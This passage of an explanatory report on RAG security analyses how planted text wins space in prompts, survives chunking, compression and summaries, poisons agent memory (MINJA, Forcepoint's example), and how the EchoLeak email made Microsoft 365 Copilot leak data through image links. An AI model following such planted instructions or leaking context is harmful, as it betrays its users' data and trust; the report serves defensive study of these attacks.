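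In a further test by Chang and colleagues, adding correct documents protected GPT-4o well against a plain false claim but much less well against one that seemed to come from a recent, official source. They took 118 questions that GPT-3.5 could answer from memory, changed the correct answer in genuine documents to a false one, and mixed the altered documents with correct ones. GPT-4o gave the false answer to 18% of questions when half of the documents were correct, and to 2.5% when three quarters were. With signs of authority added to the altered documents, the figures were 56% and 46%.

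Evidence chains also help accurate documents. Chang and colleagues rewrote accurate supporting documents as chains and mixed them with false ones. When three quarters of the documents were false, the rewriting raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 80% to 88% and GPT-3.5's from 61% to 76%. The owner of a collection can therefore make accurate text more competitive by stating the whole answer in one passage. Signs of authority are harder to use this way unless the system can check them, since anyone can type an institution's name and a date.

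Evidence from outside the collection can weaken the attack too. AuthChain's attack success rate with GPT-3.5 fell from 74–90% to 54–61% when three rounds of related conversation came before the question. Chang and colleagues suggest that the conversation may have contained support for the correct answer.

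## What can go wrong when the chosen chunks are packed into the prompt?

After retrieval and any reranking, the system has a ranked list of chunks that may not all fit into the prompt. Builders often reserve a fixed number of tokens for retrieved text, and the packing rule determines which chunks the model reads, so a legitimate chunk can be left out even if it ranks second.

### One budget under different rules

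Suppose the tenant's question about the heat pump's filter returns four chunks from four sources, and the budget is 1,500 tokens. The first chunk is planted and has 900 tokens. The second has 700 tokens and contains the true cleaning interval. The other two, with 500 and 400 tokens, cover other parts of the pump.

| Packing rule | What the prompt holds | True answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rank order, stop when a chunk does not fit | 900 planted | Missing |
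| Rank order, skip what does not fit | 900 planted, 500 other | Missing |
| Rank order, truncate the chunk that overflows | 900 planted, first 600 of the 700 | Present unless it is in the last 100 tokens |
| At most 500 tokens per source | 500 planted, first 500 of the 700, 500 other | Present if it is in the first 500 tokens |
| Best score per token first | 400 other, 500 other | Missing |
| One chunk per prompt, then combine the answers | Each chunk in its own prompt | Present, next to the false answer |

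Under the first two rules, the planted chunk is long enough to keep the answer out of the prompt. The top two chunks total 1,600 tokens, 100 over the budget. Skipping the second chunk lets other chunks fill more of the budget, but their text doesn't help the tenant. Both top chunks would fit if the planted chunk had 800 tokens or fewer.

Truncation usually preserves the answer in this case, because a 30-token sentence at a random position in the 700-token chunk remains whole 85% of the time.

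The per-source limit trims both top chunks, and the prompt includes the true answer as long as it comes early enough in its chunk. This protection depends on how the software identifies a source. An attacker who publishes three documents under different names gets three 500-token allowances, enough to fill the whole budget.

In *Recall Is Not Enough*, Bala (2026) tests a packer that adds whichever piece of text contributes most per token. If all four chunks have similar scores, the packer takes the shortest first, and the two longest, which contain the false claim and the true one, no longer fit. A planted chunk of 300 tokens would be added first and still leave no room for the answer, although the answer would fit in plain rank order. Padding a planted text therefore helps the attacker when chunks are packed in rank order but hurts when they are packed by contribution per token.

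Some packers also penalise repetition. *AdaGReS* (2025) describes one that picks the chunk *x* with the highest gain at each step:

gain(*x*) = α × similarity to the question − β × summed similarity to the chunks already chosen

Penalizing similarity to chunks already chosen removes near-copies of a planted chunk, but it can also remove the correction, because a false claim and its correction share a subject and much of their wording. Suppose, with invented numbers, that α = 1, β = 0.5 and the planted chunk has already been chosen. An honest chunk with a similarity of 0.78 to the question and 0.80 to the planted chunk has a gain of 0.38. A chunk about wiring, with similarities of 0.50 and 0.20, has a gain of 0.40 and is added first.

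If the model answers from each chunk separately, the chunks don't share a context budget, so a long chunk cannot displace another. Any conflict between chunks must then be resolved when the answers are combined. *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) describes a defence that first checks documents in isolation, and notes that an attacker could exploit this by writing text that is harmless alone but misleading next to other documents.

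These problems matter most when chunks differ in length, as they do with splitters that follow a page's layout. With uniform 512-token chunks, a 1,500-token budget holds two whole chunks, and an attacker must take the top two places in the ranking to fill it.

### How often packing loses the answer

Packing can discard the answer even without an attacker. Bala tested several packing rules on HotpotQA questions with a budget of 160 tokens, checking whether a correct answer still appeared in the packed text. Even when the retriever had found every document needed, the answer was missing from the packed text in 27% of cases. The model's response exactly matched the reference answer 50% of the time when the packed text contained the answer and 11% when it didn't.

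The 27% is slightly too high, because it includes some cases where the text gave the answer in other words. The budget was also very tight, about a tenth of the one in the example above. Switching from plain rank order to Bala's per-token packer still raised exact matches from 31% to 36%, while using slightly fewer tokens.

### What the evidence for packing attacks consists of

Palanisamy and colleagues treat packing attacks as a separate category. They say an attacker can plant one text long enough to dominate the prompt, or several that fill it with similar content. An attacker can also exploit the point where the software truncates text, or a position to which the model gives more weight. They warn that these attacks are hard to detect because each document may look harmless and relevant by itself. Their survey reports no new experiments, and the papers it cites support only part of this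 list.

Saturation has the best support. In *Towards More Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, which the survey cites, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2024) gave six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, ten passages per question. Every model's answers got worse as the number of false passages rose from one to five. When they kept one false passage and added more genuine passages from the collection, the answers barely improved. They suggest that the number of false passages matters more than their share of the prompt.

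Accurate passages helped when they answered the question directly. Su and colleagues had a language model write such passages, and adding two or four of them consistently offset some of the damage from the false passage. The ordinary passages were also accurate but often didn't contain enough information to answer the question, which would explain why adding more of them did so little.

*Understanding and Mitigating Inference-Time Overreliance Using Agentic Memory* (2026) reports a similar pattern in agents that store and retrieve memories. With a fixed retrieval budget, all four defences tested got worse as planted entries took up more of the retrieved text.

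The survey cites *DeRAG* (Wang and Yu, 2025) for attacks on token budgets and truncation, but the paper's experiment has no token budget, packing rule or truncation. It does show that a bad chunk among the retrieved ones can do harm. The attacker controls the user's question instead of a document, and adds up to five tokens to it so that the retriever ranks an unrelated chunk higher. On SQuAD, exact matches fell from 32% to 16% when that chunk reached the top ten, and to 5% when it ranked first, although these groups contain different questions.

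The claim about length has no experimental support in the cited work either. Su and colleagues varied the number of false passages in the prompt, not their length. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that a planted passage in the top *k* displaces legitimate evidence under the same token budget, but it doesn't measure this effect separately. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) studies an attacker who can rewrite passages after retrieval and before they enter the prompt, but cannot change which ones the system selects.

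The arithmetic of packing therefore makes attacks that use length or truncation possible, but none of these papers measures how often they work. Palanisamy and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have no standard measure of how much legitimate evidence survives hostile packing. Bala's check could provide one if a builder ran it with and without a planted chunk and compared the results.

### Position in the prompt

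The survey's claim about position is based on *Lost in the Middle*, a 2023 paper by Nelson Liu and colleagues. They found that models used a document less reliably when it was in the middle of a long prompt than near either end. GPT-3.5's accuracy could drop by more than 20 percentage points.

Newer models show much smaller differences. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, using 20 documents per question, only one of which contained the answer. They moved that document between five positions and recorded the gap between the best and worst results.

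| Model | Gap in English | Average gap over four languages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 points | 8.0 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.8 points | 3.3 points |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 points | 4.1 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 points | 2.2 points |

Most models still did slightly better when the document was at the beginning or end. Letting the DeepSeek models reason at length before answering made the results more even. With 500 questions per language, chance may account for part of a two-point gap. The test was also easy in one respect, because the other 19 documents were a random selection and were rarely plausible alternatives to the right one.

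The effect can still be large in other material. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) placed problems among different kinds of filler. When the filler included solutions, three of four newer models did about as well with a problem in the middle of 64,000 tokens as with one at the end. When the filler was only questions, all four did worse in the middle. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) offers a reason why the effect persists. Its mathematical model of transformers, the architecture behind most language models, favours both ends of the text before any training.

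An attacker doesn't usually choose the position of a planted chunk. If the software pastes chunks in rank order, a planted chunk that ranks highest also comes first, which is a favoured position. In other systems, rank doesn't determine position. For example, the system in *From Context to EDUs* (2025) selects passages by score and then puts them back into their original document order.

Position may still matter little in practice. According to *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026), Cuconasu and colleagues found in 2025 that position has a marginal effect in practical RAG, where misleading passages can occupy the favoured positions as easily as useful ones. Reordering the chunks also made little difference to most attacks in Hu and colleagues' tests.

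Builders can also overreact to the effect by cutting the middle of a long context. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) points out that hard-to-use text may still be necessary, and that cutting the middle removes any answer there.

### Competing claims in long contexts

A model can also fail when the true answer is in the prompt and in a good position, because other text competes with it. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) separates this competition from the effect of length by keeping the text's length and the answer's position fixed and changing only the surrounding text. Each test text contains one sentence giving a secret code for a common noun, such as "river", and ends by asking for that code.

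In the neutral version, the surrounding text was random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence. In the competing version, it was sentences in the same format that gave codes for nouns from a list of 51. Some of these happened to give a different code for the noun in the question.

Neutral text did almost no harm. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, answered 96–100% of the questions correctly with 8,000 to 32,000 tokens of neutral text, but only 11–21% when texts of the same lengths contained competing sentences. In shorter texts of up to about 2,000 tokens, the five models tested answered 97–100% correctly when no sentence contradicted the true one, and 25–52% when at least one did. Sentences about other nouns had little effect. By analogy, pages about other pumps' filters should harm the tenant less than one page that gives a different interval for the same filter.

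Liu explains this through attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs the earlier tokens as it produces the next one. The weights add up to 1, so

share of the evidence = its weight / (its weight + the weight of everything else)

Suppose the evidence has a raw attention weight of 400 and each neutral token has a weight of 0.1. With 1,000 neutral tokens in the prompt, the evidence gets 400 / 500 = 80% of the attention. Adding one contradicting sentence that also weighs 400 cuts this to 400 / 900 = 44%. Adding 4,000 more neutral tokens instead would have the same effect.

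In 126,473 trials, the measured share accounted for 35–58% of the variation in the drop in performance, depending on the model, while text length accounted for 2–8%. Qwen2.5-1.5B did well until the share fell to about 0.35, then its performance dropped steeply.

These results are limited because the task is synthetic and the models in the retrieval experiments have at most 3 billion parameters. Liu measured attention without changing it, so the share of attention predicts failure but may not cause it. The average number of contradictions also grew with text length, from 0.8 in 512-token texts to about 50 in the longest.

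The low scores also don't show that the models failed, because nothing in the text indicates which of two codes is correct and even a perfect reader could only guess. A tenant's RAG system has a similar problem if the planted chunk looks as reliable as the genuine one.

An experiment with ordinary text found a smaller effect. In *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading*, Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026) gave two small models 20 Wikipedia excerpts, only one of which contained the answer. The other 19 ranked high for the question, but none was planted to contradict the answer. Phi-2's exact matches fell from 52.5% with the right excerpt alone to 24.5% with all 20. When they replaced 15 of the strong competitors with low-ranked passages of about the same length, the figure rose only to 30.5%. Most of the loss remained, which suggests that real passages interfere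 more than random numbers do, or that four strong competitors are enough to cause most of it.

### Do very large context windows remove the problem?

A larger window reduces displacement. The tenant's four chunks total 2,500 tokens, so a 5,000-token budget holds all of them, and a planted chunk can no longer push out the true answer by being long. The prompt then contains both the false interval and the true one, and the model has to choose between them.

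*Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues, 2026) analyses why more room in the prompt may not help. In its simplified model, each competing item has a random attention score, and the evidence loses if any one of them scores high enough. If each has a 0.1% chance of doing so, the evidence wins 90% of the time against 100 competitors (0.999¹⁰⁰) but only 37% of the time against 1,000. For the evidence to stay equally reliable, its lead must grow roughly with √(log *N*), where *N* is the number of effective competitors, so going from 100 to 10,000 requires a lead about 40% larger.

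That growth is slow, and *N* counts only text similar enough to compete, so a large window full of unrelated material is a minor problem in this model. Planted text is a harder case because an attacker writes it to match the question, so its score isn't random. A few planted passages may have the same effect as thousands of random ones. Filtering the context lowers *N*, but Ghaffari and colleagues note that it helps only if the filter keeps the evidence.

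Better reasoning may help more than more room in the prompt. Li and colleagues examined 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better when it reasoned at length. In 25 of them, the version without extended reasoning failed to reconcile conflicting documents. None of those conflicts came from an attacker, however, and a model that compares two claims carefully still needs a basis for favoring one.

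## Which context engineering practices help an attacker, and which hinder one?

Many builders add steps to the basic pipeline, often to repair the damage that splitting does to legitimate documents. Some steps restore the context a chunk lost. Others shorten what a model has already read, or store it for later. Researchers have measured attacks on systems that use late chunking and on systems with long-term memory. The effects of contextual retrieval, expansion and compression on planted text are mostly inferred from how these practices work.

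### Late chunking

A splitter can leave a chunk without the word that identifies its subject. *Late Chunking* (Günther, Mohr and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the opening of Wikipedia's article on Berlin. The first sentence names the city, while the next two refer to it as "its" and "the city". An embedding model that processes either of those two sentences alone cannot connect it with Berlin.

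Late chunking runs the embedding model before splitting the document, instead of after. The model processes the whole document and computes a list of numbers for every token, so the numbers for "its" reflect the earlier mention of Berlin. The software then applies the chunk boundaries and averages the lists within each chunk to produce the chunk's embedding. Late chunking therefore changes a chunk's embedding but not its text.

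In the Berlin example, the second sentence's similarity to the word "Berlin" rose from 0.71 to 0.82 and the third's rose from 0.75 to 0.85, while the first's stayed at 0.85. The gains in actual searches were modest. With 256-token chunks, the average score on a standard ranking measure rose from 52.2 to 54.0 out of 100 across four datasets and three embedding models.

Late chunking also had a modest measured effect on one attack, CRCP. It lowered CRCP's score by about 10 points with the smallest chunks, though the score stayed above 70%, and by almost nothing with the largest.

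CRCP was the only attack that Nie and colleagues tested with late chunking. The older attacks might respond differently, because their match to the question was spread across the whole document. Late chunking could restore part of that match by giving each chunk's embedding some of the document's overall meaning. This is uncertain, because CRCP's chunks also matched the question less well than the whole document did, yet late chunking still made CRCP less effective.

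Late chunking may also help someone who can only add a sentence to another person's page. Suppose a comment below the heat pump guide's section on filters reads "It never needs cleaning." Embedded alone, the comment has no connection to filters, but with late chunking its embedding also reflects the section above it. If its similarity to the tenant's question rose as the second Berlin sentence's did, from 0.71 to 0.82, it would overtake an honest chunk at 0.78. The comment may reach the shortlist and still fail, because a reranker and the language model would both receive a sentence that doesn't mention a filter.

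### Contextual retrieval

Anthropic's *Introducing Contextual Retrieval*, published in September 2024, describes a way to add missing context to chunks. Before indexing, a language model reads the whole document and one chunk, then writes 50 to 100 tokens that place the chunk in the document. The software puts this description in front of the chunk and computes the embedding and the keyword index from the combined text. A chunk that contains only "every three months" might get a description such as "cleaning interval for the heat pump's filter".

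Anthropic measured how often relevant material was missing from the top 20 chunks:

| Method | Missing from the top 20 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary embeddings | 5.7% |
| Embeddings with descriptions | 3.7% |
| The same, plus keyword search with descriptions | 2.9% |
| The same, plus a reranker choosing 20 of 150 chunks | 1.9% |

Merola and Singh (2025), in *Reconstructing Context*, compared contextual retrieval with late chunking. They concluded that contextual retrieval preserves meaning better but needs more computing power, and that neither technique is a definitive solution. Their evidence on contextual retrieval is thin, because hardware limited that test to 50 queries and about 300 documents.

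Neither work includes an attack, but the descriptions should help any passage that lost its subject when the splitter cut it, including a planted one. Confundo and CRCP need training or optimisation to make each piece of text understandable on its own. With contextual retrieval, the system's own model does part of this for every document in the collection.

The descriptions can also counteract dilution. In the toy model used earlier, 40 planted tokens in a 512-token chunk about something else give the chunk a similarity of 0.27 to the question. If the language model adds a 75-token description that covers only the planted claim and matches the question as well as the claim does, the relevant share of the text rises from 8% to 20%, and the similarity to 0.39. A description of the page's main subject would dilute the claim a little more.

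Another risk is that the model writing the descriptions reads the entire document, so an instruction planted anywhere in it reaches a language model during indexing, before any user has asked a question. If the model followed the instruction, the descriptions of honest chunks from the same document could change too. Someone who can post only one comment below the heat pump guide might influence the descriptions of all five of its chunks. Whether this works depends on how well the indexing model resists instructions in the text it reads, which Anthropic's article does not test.

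A builder can limit the damage by keeping the description separate from the chunk in the prompt. Anthropic suggests this to improve answers, but it also lets the answering model distinguish the document's own words from generated text. A description could also identify a chunk as a reader's comment, if the builder asks for this and the indexing model reports it correctly.

### Expansion to neighbours or the parent document

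Small chunks are easier to match precisely, but a model often needs more text to answer well, so many systems search small chunks and then expand the results. Neighbour expansion adds the chunks immediately before and after each match. Parent-document retrieval replaces each match with the larger section or whole document that contains it.

In benign text, this can repair a dangerous split between chunks. If an instruction and the sentence that restricts it are in different chunks, retrieving either chunk now brings in both.

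Adding neighbouring chunks to a retrieved chunk also helps planted text. With 128-token chunks and no overlap, a 100-token passage at a random position stays whole only 23% of the time, but it never spans more than two chunks. If the retriever returns either chunk, adding one neighbour on each side puts the complete passage in the prompt, provided it fits the budget. This works for any passage of up to 129 tokens.

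Expansion cannot help a passage if none of its pieces is retrieved, but it could still undo much of the protection that splitting seems to give. For example, some of the Confundo texts trained without the pipeline term reached the prompt but did not produce the false answer. If they failed because splitting had separated parts of the claim, expansion would put those parts back together.

Neighbour expansion would also help the attacks that De Stefano and colleagues found were weaker when the trigger was far from the false claim. With 1,000-character chunks, a claim 300 words below the trigger is usually in the next chunk, which neighbour expansion would add to the context.

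If expansion comes after reranking, the reranker scores only the small chunk, and the model also reads surrounding text that has not been scored against the question. This unscored text makes up two thirds of what the model reads with one neighbour on each side, and seven eighths with a 1,024-token parent section and 128-token chunks. An attacker who writes a whole page needs only one relevant paragraph to bring in everything around it. Reranking the expanded text would close this gap, but it would take more computation and dilute short answers more.

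Expansion is less useful to an attacker who controls only a comment, because the text it adds comes from the legitimate page. The false claim about the filter may then appear right next to the manufacturer's cleaning interval.

### Agents that search and compress

An agent may search many times for one task, and each search is another chance for planted text to enter the prompt. If each search had an independent 10% chance of retrieving the text, the chance that at least one of ten searches would retrieve it is about 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Real searches within a task overlap, so the true figure is usually lower. But the agent writes its own queries, which may be harder for an attacker to predict than a user's question.

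Zhang and Sun (2026) report in *AGORA* that an agent's history can exceed 100,000 tokens by the thirtieth step in WebShop, a simulated online store. Developers compress that history to save money and keep it within the context window, so an attacker's planted text has to survive compression as well as retrieval.

One type of compressor deletes the tokens it estimates to be most predictable from the surrounding text. The usual measure is self-information, −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability a language model assigns to the token. A token with a probability of 1/2 carries 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 carries 10 bits. In "the filter never needs cleaning", the least predictable word is "never", so such a compressor may well keep the core of the false claim. It might also keep the odd strings that gradient-based attacks produce, which are highly unpredictable.

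Such compressors are unsuitable for agents anyway. Zhang and Sun tested two families of them in 17 combinations of task, model and method, and the average reward fell to 0.05 or less in every one. The compressors deleted brackets, identifiers and verbs that the agent needed to give valid commands.

Their own compressor, AGORA, keeps or removes whole steps, each an action and its result. It always keeps the system instructions, the task, the latest observation and the two most recent steps. A small model scores the older steps, and the highest-scoring ones fill the remaining space. To train that model, Zhang and Sun ran the agent several times with a given step in its history and several times without it. The more often the next action changed, the more important they considered the step. When the target was a quarter of the original length, agents kept about 92% of their uncompressed performance.

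This way of measuring importance could favour an attacker, because a planted instruction that works changes the agent's next action and so counts as important. The training data was not built around attacks, and Zhang and Sun did not test planted text, so it is unknown whether the scorer would keep it. Planted text in the latest two steps stays regardless of the scorer. However, keeping whole steps leaves a claim next to the action that fetched it, so the agent can still see which page the claim came from.

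A simpler method hides old tool results and keeps the record of the agent's actions. Planted text eventually disappears from the history, but any decision based on it remains. Zhang and Sun cite earlier work on coding agents in which hiding old results matched summarisation at about half the cost. In their own tests on simulated household tasks, the method preserved only 43–64% of performance.

### Summaries that lose the source

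A summariser rewrites the history instead of selecting from it, so it can drop the source of a claim. Suppose an agent's history contains the sentence "According to an anonymous comment on a tenants' forum, the filter never needs cleaning." A summary might shorten this to "The filter never needs cleaning," which omits the reason to doubt the claim. If a later model call receives only the summary, its context doesn't show whether the claim came from the manufacturer or from a stranger.

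Idan Habler, a security researcher at Cisco, describes a similar problem in Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026). Habler uses the term "trust laundering" for mixing untrusted data with trusted data until both look like normal context. How often summaries drop a source remains an open question here, because the interview gives no figures and Zhang and Sun measured whether agents completed their tasks, not whether claims kept their sources.

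Summarising can also solve technical problems for an attacker. The planted claim may be spread over several sentences in a long page, where chunking could split it and other text could dilute it. The agent's own model then condenses it into one short statement that names its subject, which fits in a single chunk if the system stores the summary for later searches. A good summariser might also detect a contradiction and mention both versions, but only if its input includes the honest source too.

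### Instructions scattered in fragments

Splitting an instruction into pieces protects a system only if no model puts the pieces back together. Lee, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents reassemble such pieces in *Divide and Inject*. The researchers placed fragments of a harmful instruction in emails, code repositories and chat messages that an agent would read during an ordinary task. They ran seven models on 81 combinations of task and attack goal, such as leaking or deleting data. An attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action.

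The scattered instructions succeeded in 61.4% of cases on average, compared with 32.8% for complete instructions optimised by the same kind of search. Their success rate ranged from 8.6% for GPT-5.6-Luna to 91.4% for Gemma-4-31B. Scattering made almost no difference for GPT-4.1 (58.0% against 56.8%), and another attack with complete instructions did better on Ministral-3-14B. The scattered instructions still averaged 47.6% when the parts arrived in separate tool outputs, although they never succeeded against GPT-5.6-Luna.

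These figures assume an attacker who can run the target agent up to 129 times while refining each attack. Without refinement, scattered instructions succeeded in only 5.1% of cases. Lee and colleagues also designed the pieces to be recombined, unlike those that a splitter produces by accident.

The study still weakens the case for checking chunks one at a time, since no single chunk contains the whole instruction. Limiting what the agent reads may help more. When Lee and colleagues removed part of the instruction from attacks that had worked, the success rate fell to between 0% and 29%, depending on the model and environment. A retriever that delivers only some of the pieces should stop many such attacks. An agent that opens whole documents or expands its search results is more likely to collect them all. In another test of four models, scattered instructions never succeeded in short texts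 but succeeded 75.3% of the time on average in long ones. This fits Anthropic's advice to give a model the smallest useful set of tokens, though Lee and colleagues did not test trimming as a defence.

### Memory as a second retrieval store

Some agents keep notes from one session to the next to reuse preferences, facts and solutions. When a new request arrives, the software searches these notes and puts the best matches in the prompt. The notes, known as the agent's memory, are thus a second collection of retrievable text, and the agent writes much of it. In memory poisoning, an attacker gets false or harmful entries into that collection.

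Entries compete for space in the prompt much as they do in ordinary retrieval, with two differences. Entries are often short enough to store whole, so splitting rarely breaks them. Many agents also store a past question with its solution and find it by comparing the new question with the old one, so an attacker who has already asked a similar question can get a very close match.

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, showed that an ordinary user can exploit this. Their attack, MINJA, needs no direct access to the memory, but all users must share that memory. The attacker asks questions containing a false explanation, for instance that one patient's data is now stored under another patient's number. The agent accepts this in its reasoning, and the software saves the exchange. The attacker then repeats the process with less and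 less of the explanation, while the earlier entries lead the agent to the same wrong conclusion. The memory ends up holding normal-looking questions with corrupted reasoning. When someone else asks about the first patient, the agent retrieves these entries as examples and looks up the second patient's data instead.

Dong and colleagues attacked GPT-4 and GPT-4o agents for medical records, online shopping and multiple-choice questions. On average, 98.2% of the attacker's queries produced the intended corrupted reasoning, and the attack later succeeded on 76.8% of the victims' questions. This success rate ranged from 57.0% for swapped patient numbers to 98.9% for the shopping agent with GPT-4o.

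The memories in these tests were small. The shopping and multiple-choice agents started with none, and the medical agent started with four entries. During the attack, other users added 30 to 50 harmless queries, none of which concerned the attacker's target. Dong and colleagues also varied that number:

| Task | 25 harmless queries | 50 | 75 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient numbers | 68.9% | 61.1% | 44.4% | 31.1% |
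| Medications | 95.6% | 87.8% | 82.2% | 88.9% |
| Online shopping | 98.9% | 97.8% | 96.7% | 97.8% |

Only the patient-number attack weakened substantially. Dong and colleagues suggest that questions about different patients are short and similar, so harmless entries about other patients can outrank the planted ones.

### Do the results hold in a memory that is already in use?

In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) argued that MINJA's results came from idealised conditions. They repeated the attack on a medical records agent with two smaller models, after first giving the memory six legitimate entries, two of them about the targeted patient.

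| Memory before the attack | Entries retrieved | Success, GPT-4o-mini | Success, Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 3 | 62% | 53% |
| Six legitimate entries | 3 | 6% | 0% |
| Six legitimate entries | 5 | 20% | 13% |
| Six legitimate entries | 10 | 38% | 27% |

The large drop in the second row suggests that what the memory contains matters more than how full it is. In Dong and colleagues' tests, even 100 entries about other subjects often had little effect. Here, a handful of entries nearly stopped the attack because two of them were about the same patient and competed for the same questions. A hospital's memory could therefore hold millions of entries and still be vulnerable to an attack concerning a newly arrived patient, if none of the entries are about that patient. Similarly, attacks on document collections are easiest on questions that the collection answers badly.

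The rise in the last two rows is probably exaggerated. The attacker planted four entries in these tests, so the memory held ten unless entries from earlier runs remained. Retrieving ten entries would then return the whole memory, which would never happen with a large one.

The criticism also has limits. Sunil and colleagues used one pair of patients and 50 versions of the attack's wording. Their agent compared questions by counting the single-character edits needed to turn one into the other, while Dong and colleagues mainly used embeddings. Part of the difference in results may come from the comparison method or from the models.

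### What builders store, and how they label it

Basic maintenance, such as removing duplicate text, can stop some attacks. According to *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), it would prevent an earlier attack called Zombie Agents, which needed the agent to store the same text hundreds of times.

Deciding which entries deserve trust is harder. Sunil and colleagues had a model give each candidate entry a trust score before storing it. With GPT-4o-mini, the system rejected all 23 candidates, including harmless ones, so it stored nothing. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 entries with a perfect score, and 54 of them were planted.

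*Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) explains that a cryptographic signature shows which component wrote a memory entry but not whether the entry is true. If an attacker takes over a plugin with permission to write to memory, any false entries the plugin writes will carry valid signatures.

Keeping the source with each entry would at least preserve information that summaries tend to lose. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes a proposal of this kind from the security company Forcepoint, in which the software would record where each memory came from and whether a user had confirmed it, and would hold back an entry that contradicts an existing one. In Forcepoint's example, an assistant reads hidden text on a web page that names a certain firm as the official emergency travel agent, then recommends that firm a month later when a flight is cancelled.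 A source label could show that the only evidence was the firm's mention on a web page.

How the prompt presents memories may matter too. *Membrane* (2026) tested a safety filter that consults stored examples of harmful and harmless requests. Even when an attacker wrote entries directly into the store, harmful requests got past the filter in at most 2.5% of cases, compared with 2.1% without poisoning. The paper attributes this to presenting retrieved entries as context without authority over the decision. But few planted entries were retrieved, so the way they were presented may explain only part of the result.

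### Memory poisoning in real products

An ordinary prompt injection usually loses its effect when the conversation ends. In O'Flaherty's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (2026), David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the IT company Conscia, says that an assistant may recall a planted memory and act on it weeks later, in a conversation that doesn't involve the attacker. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories* describes a study of 2,614 simulated attack sequences. Some attacks looked normal at every step and showed their effects only in later interactions, so a test that ends after one conversation would miss them.

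Researchers have demonstrated the technique on real products. MemoryTrap, for example, compromises the memory of the coding agent Claude Code. Cisco's Habler says the method has been disclosed and fixed. TechRadar also reports demonstrations against ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot. These demonstrations don't show how often attackers use the technique.

Companies have tried a milder form for advertising. Help Net Security's *That “summarize with AI” button might be manipulating you* (2026) reports that Microsoft found 50 different memory-altering prompts from 31 organisations over 60 days. Many were attached to website buttons that offered to summarise a page with AI. Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a prompt that also told it to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft counted attempts, so its figures don't show how many assistants stored the instruction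 or changed their recommendations.

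## Who shapes text for retrieval outside the laboratory?

The best-documented case of text written for a commercial product to retrieve is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers at Aim Security found in January 2025. Copilot answers employees' questions from their organisation's email, files and chats. Outsiders can't use it, but they can email an employee, and Copilot could retrieve that email along with the organisation's own documents.

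### EchoLeak: one email on many topics

An email about a single subject matches only questions about that subject, so the attacker has to guess what the employee will ask. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, the discoverers' own report, Ravia (2025) says this approach has a relatively poor retrieval rate. The attacker can instead cover many subjects, which Ravia calls "RAG spraying", by sending either many emails or one long email that the system will split into chunks. Aim Security used one long email, presenting each section as being about a different office topic and repeating the attacker's instructions in each.

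An email can be retrieved more often if its sections cover more subjects. Suppose, hypothetically, that an employee's questions are equally likely to be about any of 50 subjects, and that Copilot retrieves any email section on the same subject as the question. An email about one subject would then reach the prompt for 2% of questions, and an email with sections on ten subjects would reach it for 20%. Over 20 questions, the chance of at least one retrieval would rise from 33% (1 − 0.98²⁰) to 99% (1 − 0.8²⁰).

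Splitting the text helps the attacker here because each section can match a question on its own, without the other nine diluting the match. Repeating the instructions in every section also protects them if a chunk boundary cuts through one copy.

Ravia reports that the email came up for questions on various topics, but gives no retrieval rate and no comparison with a single-topic email. The details of Copilot's retrieval are not public, and Ravia assumes for simplicity that it compares embeddings.

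Once Copilot retrieved the email, the instructions told the model to put the most sensitive information in its context into the web address of an image. The user's browser would load the image automatically, sending the information to the attacker. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes the safeguards that failed. For example, Microsoft's classifier for planted instructions missed the email because it read like a request to a human recipient, and a filter for outside links missed a less common way of writing them. The discoverers call the attack "zero-click" because the victim doesn't have to click on anything, though the victim does have to ask Copilot a question that retrieves the email.

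Microsoft fixed the EchoLeak flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and the details became public on 11 June. According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, Microsoft stated in its advisory that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild and that users did not need to act. Ravia also writes that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind in their subtitle, meaning that the product was in commercial use. The only documented attack was the researchers' own demonstration.

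A year later, Microsoft disclosed another flaw that could let an outsider obtain information from the same product. *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) attributes the flaw to command injection and does not mention retrieval, so the disclosure is not evidence that anyone has reused the many-topics method.

### Generative engine optimization

Marketers openly shape text for retrieval. Generative engine optimization (GEO) means making web content more likely to appear in AI-generated answers, much as search engine optimization is meant to make pages rank higher in search results. Microsoft (2026) cites a study by the Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade association, in which 73% of marketers said they were prioritizing content optimized for AI-generated answers.

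The term "generative engine optimization" comes from a 2023 paper by Pranjal Aggarwal and colleagues. They gave GPT-3.5 five web pages per question, rewrote one of the pages in nine ways and measured how much of the answer drew on it. Adding quotations, statistics or citations worked best, with gains of up to about 40%, while stuffing the page with keywords helped little. The rewritten page was already among the five, so the experiment didn't test whether rewriting a page makes it more likely to be retrieved.

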